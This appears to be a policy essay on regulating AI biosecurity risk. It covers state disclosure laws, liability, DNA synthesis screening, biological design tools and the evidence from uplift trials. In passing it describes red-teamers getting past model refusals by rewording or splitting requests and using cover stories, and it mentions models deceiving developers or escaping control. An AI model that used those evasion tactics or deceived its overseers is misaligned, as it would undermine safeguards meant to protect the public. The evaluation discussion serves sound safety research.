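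Biology provides a clear example of why evaluation is needed. A company may report that its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. State officials can check that it published the figure and that the figure agrees with its other documents. But someone has to try to get past the filters to find out whether the figure is true, and SB 53 does not provide for a state tester or require an outside audit.

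Incident reports have a different weakness, which is how the laws define an incident. IRMI's summary of the RAISE Act includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk counts even if nobody is hurt. But if a chatbot gave a man a working method for growing a dangerous pathogen, and the police arrested him before he started, the developer would probably not have to report it under either state's law, because nobody was injured and the model deceived no one. If it chose not to, regulators would get no official report of the sort of near miss that airlines and hospitals study closely.

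European experience suggests that companies will not fill such gaps on their own. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this. New York can address some uncertainty of this kind by writing regulations, but in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

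### Damages after a biological attack

Lyons expects lawsuits to achieve much of what others want a regulator to do. Each case would show which capabilities and design choices injure people, companies would adjust, and industry standards would develop from the results. He adds that companies already have commercial reasons to be careful. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of its own test results, without an order from any official, and shared it with a small group of companies that could use it to repair security flaws.

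Supporters of government approval object that no company could pay for a pandemic, which weakens the deterrent. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. In a rough example, an engineered outbreak would cost the same amount, the developer has assets of $1 trillion, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the outbreak from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000.

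- The public's expected saving is $16 trillion × 1/100,000, or $160 million a year.
- The company's expected saving in damages is at most $1 trillion × 1/100,000, or $10 million a year.

If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is well worth the money for the public, but a company that worries only about lawsuits would not buy it. The true gap would be wider, because much of a developer's value lies in future business that would collapse once people learned what its model had done. Most managers would not want to help cause a pandemic whatever the law said, so there is reason to hope they will be careful. But the threat of damages gives them much less additional reason to be careful than the size of the harm suggests.

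A legislature could require developers to carry insurance beyond their own assets. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds the idea interesting but does not see how insurers would price a risk that is hard to measure and has little history. He is not enthusiastic about regulation and would rather apply existing laws within each industry. His doubt extends Lyons's argument about uncertainty to Lyons's own remedy, because insurers, like regulators, need at least a rough probability.

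The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another fix in 2024. Courts could award punitive damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has the money. This could work when a model escapes its developer's control and does minor damage. Courts would have fewer chances to do this with biological attacks, because they are rare and a failed one may never be discovered.

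Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference. In an ordinary US civil case, they must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure without the model and 15 of 100 complete it with the model. About 10 of those 15 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference for any one successful attacker is one third. Victims relying on these statistics alone would lose, even though the model increased the number of successful attackers by half. In general, if the success rate is *a* without the model and *b* with it, the chance that the model made the difference is (*b* − *a*)/*b*, which exceeds one half only when *b* is more than twice *a*.

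The victims' case might still succeed if records of the attacker's conversations show where the attacker got stuck and how the model helped. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have kept those records. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, nobody else has a copy. And if that model's developer is abroad with no American assets, the victims might collect nothing even if they win in court.

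The developer would probably also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than the model, was the legal cause of the deaths. US courts are more receptive to that defence when the crime was hard to foresee. Disclosure laws would help the victims here, because a company that has published an assessment of biological misuse would struggle to claim that it did not foresee the risk. If another business had built its own service on the model, the court would also have to divide the blame between the two companies, which Lorica identifies as a difficulty even in ordinary cases. These problems make liability a poor substitute for checking beforehand whether a model helps people make weapons.

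### Regulating uses and strengthening public defences

If nobody can judge a general-purpose model in the abstract, regulators could judge what people do with it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. Medical and banking regulators already know how to recognise harms such as a missed diagnosis or an unfair loan. They can prevent such harms by requiring hospitals and banks to test a tool for the purpose they will use it for, and by punishing those that use it badly.

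Rules on how AI is used can be just as onerous as rules on models and are often much more so, as a Carnegie Endowment study (2025) points out. Rules on models put most of the burden on a few developers, while rules on use reach every business that adopts AI.

Someone planning a biological attack also doesn't belong to a regulated industry. Making a biological weapon is already a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to life in prison, but that threat does little to deter a person who expects to die. For this risk, regulating use has to mean controlling things an attacker needs besides advice, such as materials and laboratory services, or limiting how far a disease can spread.

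Limiting the spread is a matter of resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on restricting access to them or training them to behave well. Protection against an engineered disease could include testing sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, cleaning the air in public buildings and keeping factories ready to make vaccines. These measures would work whichever model the attacker had used, and would also help against natural epidemics.

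Their essay also asks how drug testing could become faster and more efficient, since faster discovery achieves little if clinical trials still take years. Slow trials would also be a problem in an outbreak. The first covid-19 vaccines came too late for many people, even though they reached the public exceptionally quickly, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Kapoor and colleagues don't agree with everyone who opposes a licence. Lyons wants industry practice and the courts to lead, whereas they want serious reform of public institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised attempts to restrict who can have powerful models, because these are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Yet the 2026 essay accepts that slowing change "can buy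 valuable time" and objects only when preserving the status quo becomes an end in itself. Public defences against disease take years to build, so someone who accepted the whole argument could still support a short biological test in the meantime.

### Britain's refusal to legislate alone

Countries that don't build frontier models have another reason to hesitate, because a testing requirement could leave them without access to those models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. He said a British rule would be "counterproductive" if it led to the country losing access to them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects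 New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

A committee of MPs had made the opposite case less than three weeks earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release when developers agree to share them. But the institute is not a regulator, and the committee says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, to require evidence of safety before release or to halt deployment. It also cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

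That autumn, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute their unreleased models, and then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The committee could cite this as evidence that voluntary access can disappear because of a decision in another country, while Reynolds could cite it as evidence that Britain depends on American goodwill and should be careful with it. A British statute could have kept an American company's model off the British market, which is the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid, but it could not have forced the company to defy Washington.

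His warning is much more plausible for a licence than for a lighter duty. A company might well launch elsewhere first if British officials could take months to approve a model. It would have less reason to leave over having to submit safety reports that it already writes for California and the European Union. California has had its disclosure law since January without losing the leading models, but this is weak evidence because most of their developers are based there. The European Union can order a model off its market, but developers would give up a far larger market by leaving it than by leaving Britain.

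The committee accepts that most leading developers are beyond British jurisdiction. It therefore wants an international agreement as well as domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a convention on AI safety.

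## The case for regulating biological data, tools and DNA orders first

An attacker who got a correct answer from a chatbot would still need materials, equipment, laboratory skill and time to correct mistakes before they could start an epidemic. At several points, someone could notice them or refuse to help. People who would regulate biology first want strict rules on the materials, and on the specialised data and software that biologists use, before governments decide what to demand of general-purpose models.

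Like the public defences that Kapoor and colleagues favour, such rules work whichever model the attacker used. An American certificate can do little about a foreign open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. But a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse that person's dangerous order as easily as one from an OpenAI customer or from someone who learned the same things in a library.

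The idea also has support among people who disagree about licences. Lyons opposes government vetting of models, but his think tank, AEI, has argued for compulsory checks on all orders of synthetic DNA in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In a public letter in June 2026, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory checks, as GEN reported in *Open Letter* (2026).

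### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who wants a gene can send its sequence to a company as text, and the company builds the molecule and mails it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, present this step as the best place to intercept misuse, because it turns a digital design into physical material. Both also worked on the Johns Hopkins plan for voluntary biosecurity certificates, so they don't see DNA rules as a reason to leave AI models alone.

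The supplier screens both the customer and the sequence. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It also runs the sequence through software that looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so when the software finds a match, the supplier first asks the customer about it. If the answers don't satisfy the supplier, it can decline the order and alert the authorities.

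DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, after one company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate vetting. The larger suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening procedure. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what a supplier must do to qualify. It must verify its customers, screen every order above a minimum length with software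 that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

A university can immediately lose funding for a violation and be cut off from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

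This is a certification scheme, and it has an advantage over those proposed for AI models. NIST can send a supplier a realistic test order and see whether the supplier stops it. Officials still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, but they don't have to estimate how much a novice learned from a conversation. The incentive resembles the one in SecureBio's plan for models, in which developers would accept testing to win federal business.

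The policy covers only federally funded buyers, which is its main gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded buyers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded buyers have little reason to pay for screening. According to NTI, the policy's own preamble acknowledges that careful firms have to compete with firms that skip the checks.

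*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes experts who welcome the new US policy on synthetic DNA but consider it incomplete. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and only to newly made benchtop machines, since trade-ins of older ones are voluntary. She also says that screening doesn't cover every way of altering a pathogen, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in a short time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a future president could revise it.

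Screening lists work best on sequences that resemble known hazards, but AI tools can now design proteins that resemble nothing in nature. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences as well.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A statute could cover private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills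 and pass the result early in 2027.

The only DNA bill to pass the House in 2026 was much weaker. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* says it would have NIST develop voluntary standards "without new federal mandates". Many people agree that DNA screening should be compulsory, but by early December Congress had made no more progress on requiring it than on certifying models.

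The cost of compliance shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading US firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill, and major suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. As with licences for models, the rules could still favour large companies over small ones. To reduce this risk, Mehta and Hopkins propose publishing clear NIST standards and encouraging a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening from a specialist instead of building their own systems.

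A law covering every sale in the United States would also bind foreign suppliers that sell there, and Americans buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The European Commission proposed its own compulsory scheme in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national screening rule, though some of its largest suppliers follow the industry consortium's procedure.

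Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the field met these goals, some suppliers would still not screen both orders and customers, which is a good argument for legally requiring all of them to do so.

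### Why a certificate for general models can miss biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genomes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. RFDiffusion, from a university laboratory in Seattle, designs proteins that do not exist in nature. Researchers use tools like these to design antibodies and antivenoms. To prepare vaccines, they also need an understanding of viruses that an attacker might want in order to cause disease.

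A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar idea and suggest what to try next. A biological design tool takes in a sequence or structure and returns another one, or a score. This output is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or test it in a laboratory. For this reason, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots could let more people do what experts can already do, while design tools could let experts cause more harm than was previously possible. The distinction is blurring as general models learn to operate specialised software for their users.

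The specimen certificate for biology, described earlier, would miss RFDiffusion for three reasons: it applies to general-purpose models, it tests whether they help a novice, and it asks questions in ordinary language. Covering biological models too, as the Romney group's framework did, would not be enough, because the threshold of 10^26 operations would still exclude them. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) gives training figures for two well-known tools, both far below that threshold.

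| Tool | What it does | Operations used in training | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules | 1.38 × 10^23 | About 700 times |
| RFDiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | About 470,000 times |

The 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. That would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFDiffusion, even though Rivera thinks RFDiffusion's ability to design new proteins could make it the more hazardous of the two. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless tools without reliably finding the dangerous ones. On ProteinGym, a public set of tests for predicting the effects of mutations, a simple model with only a handful of parameters came tenth out of 72, ahead of some much larger ones. A rule for design tools therefore needs to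 depend on what the tool can do or what data went into it.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation* quotes the act's definition, which requires such models to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 passes the compute test but produces molecular structures, so it probably falls outside the definition. The act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company could therefore have to report to the Commission on a chatbot's knowledge of virology but have no comparable duty for a specialised tool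 that designs viral proteins.

### Tiers for pathogen data

Controlling a design tool's training data is one way to limit what the tool can do. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on traits that make viruses dangerous, with level 2 for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals and level 3 for those likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form.

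The institutions that hold the data would check who wants access, keep logs and watch for unusual downloads. For the most sensitive levels, governments would pay for secure computing centres where approved researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but nobody has shown that it works for very large AI training runs.

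There is some evidence that withholding data weakens a model. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left certain viral data out of training, both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But if a developer releases the weights, others can undo this by training the model on the missing data, as researchers did with the first version of Evo shortly after its release. Controls on data and controls on weights therefore depend on each other, except where outsiders can't obtain the restricted data.

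Bloomfield and colleagues apply their plan only to newly created data, which is sensible because nobody can withdraw what is already public. They acknowledge an important assumption, that a model needs detailed measurements of how viruses behave to predict that behaviour. Some existing models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the most dangerous traits, the plan's upper levels will protect less than they expect. The plan would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, since scientists would then need to share data quickly.

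### Managed access to the tools

Managed access means deciding who may use a tool and how. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, sorts tools into four risk levels. It proposes that only tools at the lowest level be fully open. Users of the others would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks as the risk rises.

The checks could be lighter for people who use the tool online than for those who download it, because the developer can monitor an online service and keep its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already offers AlphaFold 3 in roughly this way. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

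Developers would assess the risk of their own tools, and the platforms that host them would verify users. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who follow the rules. *Know your scientist* would make federal grants conditional on universities vetting their own researchers' access to such tools. This seems better than asking a small laboratory to investigate strangers, because a university already knows who its researchers are and what they work on. However, researchers outside large institutions would need another way to get access.

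### Compulsory evaluation of a few advanced models

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI and Biosecurity* that governments require evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release. The requirement would cover only models trained with very large computing resources or on especially sensitive biological data, which would exempt most academic tools. Developers would do much of the work, but a government would have to specify the tests and decide what result was unacceptable.

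This control is the closest of the three to a minimal certificate. It could use the data levels as a trigger, so that a small model trained on level 4 data would fall under the rule even if its compute alone would not qualify it. A tester would compare the tool's predictions with laboratory measurements that were not in its training data, as ProteinGym does for ordinary proteins. But biologists should be most reluctant to measure the most dangerous traits, so testers would often have to use milder substitutes and judge how well the results apply to the dangerous ones.

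Moritz Hanke, who also worked on the data levels, and his colleagues would act even earlier, with a review of risks and benefits before anyone develops such a model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, an August 2026 editorial, describes their proposal. An early review makes most sense for open models, since the developer can still change the training data and hasn't yet released a model it might want to recall.

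| Control | What it restricts | Who does most of the work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data levels | Access to new data on dangerous traits of viruses | Laboratories and databases, with public money for secure computing | Much useful data is already public |
| Managed access | Who may use a tool, and who may download it | Developers and hosting platforms, with help from funders and universities | Small groups can't afford to host and vet users |
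| Compulsory evaluation | Release of a few advanced biological models | Their developers, and the agency that sets the tests | Few agreed tests exist |

### Objections from academic biologists

University groups build many of these tools and usually give them away. Rivera, writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, concludes that managed access is "not the most appropriate control" for current tools. A group that releases its code and weights has almost no further costs. If it had to offer the tool through an online service instead, it would need to rent servers, build the service and maintain it for years, probably without extra funding or staff. It would also have to decide which applicants to trust. Biologists are not trained to do this, and their decisions could shut out scientists at less famous institutions.

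Restrictions can also damage the science. Researchers often retrain a tool on their own data to suit a particular problem, and they need the weights to do so. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of scientists complained that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code and that users could submit only ten jobs a day. Other scientists had earlier spent time and money building an open copy of AlphaFold 2.

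Rivera also considers the controls premature. Experts have not agreed on which abilities would make a design tool dangerous, so developers have no clear way to tell whether their tools should be restricted. Protein designers add that a design on a computer harms nobody, and that they still have to make and test many candidates to find one that works. Rivera agrees that this is true today but expects future tools to need fewer attempts. He wants federal agencies to define the dangerous abilities and national laboratories to host any tool that turns out to need protection.

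The disagreement with NTI is therefore smaller than it first appears. Free hosting would remove most of the cost, and both sides support it. The complaint that controls are premature is harder to answer, because a vague rule could burden hundreds of harmless projects. But waiting is also risky for tools with open weights, because nobody can recall them. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes the National Academies' suggestion to watch for specific signs of progress and tighten controls when they appear. This would suit most tools, but evaluating a model before release would be safer if it was trained on the most sensitive virus data. So few projects would qualify that the burden on academic biology should be small.

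### Replacing a model certificate or adding to it

DNA screening is the strongest candidate to regulate first. Many suppliers already do it, much of the industry wants a law, and the test is easier to define than any test of uplift. Screening also covers people who use design tools, whom a certificate for chatbots would miss. If Congress could pass only one of the two measures in 2027, universal screening would probably be the better choice.

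Screening DNA orders still wouldn't replace a model certificate. Mehta and Hopkins write that AI now touches almost every step of developing a biological weapon, including planning and acquiring materials, and a DNA supplier sees only one of those steps. Rivera calls screening one of the last checkpoints and wants other protections before it. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) likewise treat general models, biological data, design tools and DNA screening as separate parts of prevention.

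Two imperfect controls can be worth having. If a model's safeguards stop 80 per cent of would-be attackers, and screening stops 80 per cent of those who remain, only 4 per cent get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone able to defeat one control is more likely than average to defeat the other. But even if screening stopped only half of those who remained, it would reduce the share who get through from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

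However, the two measures may compete for staff. NIST has to write the screening standards, test the software and send the test orders. Many proposals for certifying models would have CAISI, which is part of NIST, set or run the biological tests. Both jobs need people who understand dangerous pathogens and can keep secrets. If Congress adds a model certificate without funding more of these people, officials could delay the DNA rules, which are closer to working, to build a model test that nobody yet knows how to score.

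## Whether tests can show that a model makes biological attacks easier

Nobody can ethically test how many more people could carry out a biological attack with a model than without one. Testers have to measure something safer, such as how well a model answers exam questions or what beginners can do in a laboratory with its help. Tests that more closely resemble an attacker's work usually cost more and take longer.

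| Test | What a high score means | What a low score means | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written expert questions | The model knows what experts know, though a beginner may be unable to use it | The model probably can't teach the subject, if testers got its best answers | Slow to write, quick to run |
| Questions about failed experiments | The model can diagnose a problem that an expert has described well | It would be a poor substitute for an experienced colleague | Slow to write, quick to run |
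| Refusal test | The safeguards stop the kinds of request that testers thought of | The safeguards need work, though the answers that get through may be useless | Slow to write, quick to run |
| Red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker | The experts got dangerous help, so a skilled attacker might too | This team failed in the time it had | Days or weeks of specialists' time |
| Randomised laboratory trial | The model helps people like the volunteers with tasks like the ones in the trial | Any help was too small for a trial of that size to detect | Weeks in the laboratory, after long preparation |

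### Written questions and failed experiments

By 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had tested models on biology questions too hard to answer with a quick search. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) reports that the best models did about as well as doctoral students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. The models clearly had the knowledge, but a beginner might not know what to ask or might be unable to use the answer in a laboratory.

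Biologists often have to repeat a new procedure several times before it works, so a more realistic test is to describe a failed experiment and ask the model what went wrong. When the research organisation FutureHouse gave models questions like this, the models did much worse than doctoral-level researchers. However, Righetti notes that the researchers could use tools and the models could not.

The gap soon narrowed. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 per cent on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 54 per cent for experts.

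METR estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Running either test on another model costs little. But these tests often become too easy for models within months, and once almost every model does well, a certifier can't use the scores to tell them apart.

Researchers can also give the questions to people. A 2026 study used eight sets of biosecurity tasks, all done on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Scale Labs, which helped run the study, says the AI users also beat trained experts on several sets. But the AI users did worse than the models on their own, which suggests that they often ignored good advice or failed to get it. A certifier who tests only the model would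 therefore overestimate what a beginner can do with it.

### Refusals, red-teaming and written plans

A refusal test such as SecureBio's BioTIER measures a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. Safeguards can also lower a model's scores on capability tests. On SecureBio's index of biological capabilities, which combines scores from several tests, some newer models score lower than older models from the same family because developers have added safeguards that make the newer ones refuse risky tasks. The newer models may know more, and someone who gets past the refusals would have access to all of that knowledge. A certifier should therefore measure capability with the safeguards off and then test the safeguards separately.

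Safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology. A test that counted only dangerous requests would have scored the stricter version at least as well, even though it was much less useful to biologists. BioTIER avoids this mistake by including harmless questions.

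Red-teaming is more demanding because the experts can adapt. If a model refuses a request, they can reword it, split it into parts or invent a cover story. But the result depends heavily on who is on the team, so two certifiers could test the same model and disagree. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who expects that developers will no longer be able to argue that their models can't do dangerous things. They would then have to show that their precautions can contain a model that can, and red-teaming is one of the few ways to check this.

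Some developers have asked people to write attack plans, which experts grade but nobody carries out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had run a similar one with GPT-4 in 2024.

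OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates and half students. Access to the model improved the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. By April 2026 the evidence was stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those who used a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

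These trials used different tasks and graders, so the improvement from 2024 to 2026 is not a measured trend. It does suggest that models have become useful to experts, who are better at recognising wrong answers and asking good follow-up questions.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

A written plan does not show whether its author could keep cells alive or measure a tiny volume of liquid. The first tests of such practical skills were small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, some with AI and some without. The AI users seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to rule out luck.

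Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

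The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Volunteers received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

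The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. Hong and colleagues report the results for most of the individual tasks as differences and ratios, and the completion rates below are calculated from these. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better, and the 95 per cent interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

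| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

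Every interval includes 1, so none of these results is statistically significant. But the AI group was ahead on four of the five tasks and grew cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 volunteers who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the AI users grew the cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. That difference was significant, but the researchers compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so it would be a mistake to rely on this result alone.

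AI also helped people get further with tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more AI users than internet users got that far. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks. With this model, they estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all.

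The volunteers' habits may explain why the benefit was so small. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. When volunteers asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. AI users became less confident in the models over the eight weeks, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

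### How large an effect the trial could have missed

If AI had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group on the core tasks would have occurred about 76 per cent of the time. The trial's main measure therefore provides no evidence that AI helped. But so few people finished that moving one success from the internet group to the AI group would have put the AI group ahead.

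A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 150 volunteers would have given the trial 90 per cent power to detect a difference that large. The tasks were much harder than they expected. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people (6.6 per cent) succeeded.

- If AI doubled the odds to 10 to 71, the success rate would rise from 6.6 per cent to 12.3 per cent. The trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting this.
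- If AI tripled the odds to 15 to 71, the success rate would rise to 17.4 per cent. The trial had about a 73 per cent chance of detecting this.

So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of beginners who finished, the researchers would still have found "no significant difference" almost two times out of three. If a certifier treated that result as a pass, developers would have a reason to run small trials, because trials with fewer people are less likely to find a difference.

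A certificate should require the developer to show that any uplift is below a stated limit. The certifier would first set the limit at the largest increase it could tolerate, and a model would pass only if the whole 95 per cent interval lay below it. In the Hong trial, the interval for the difference on the core tasks ran from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The models of 2025 would therefore have passed under a limit of ten points but failed under a limit of five, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

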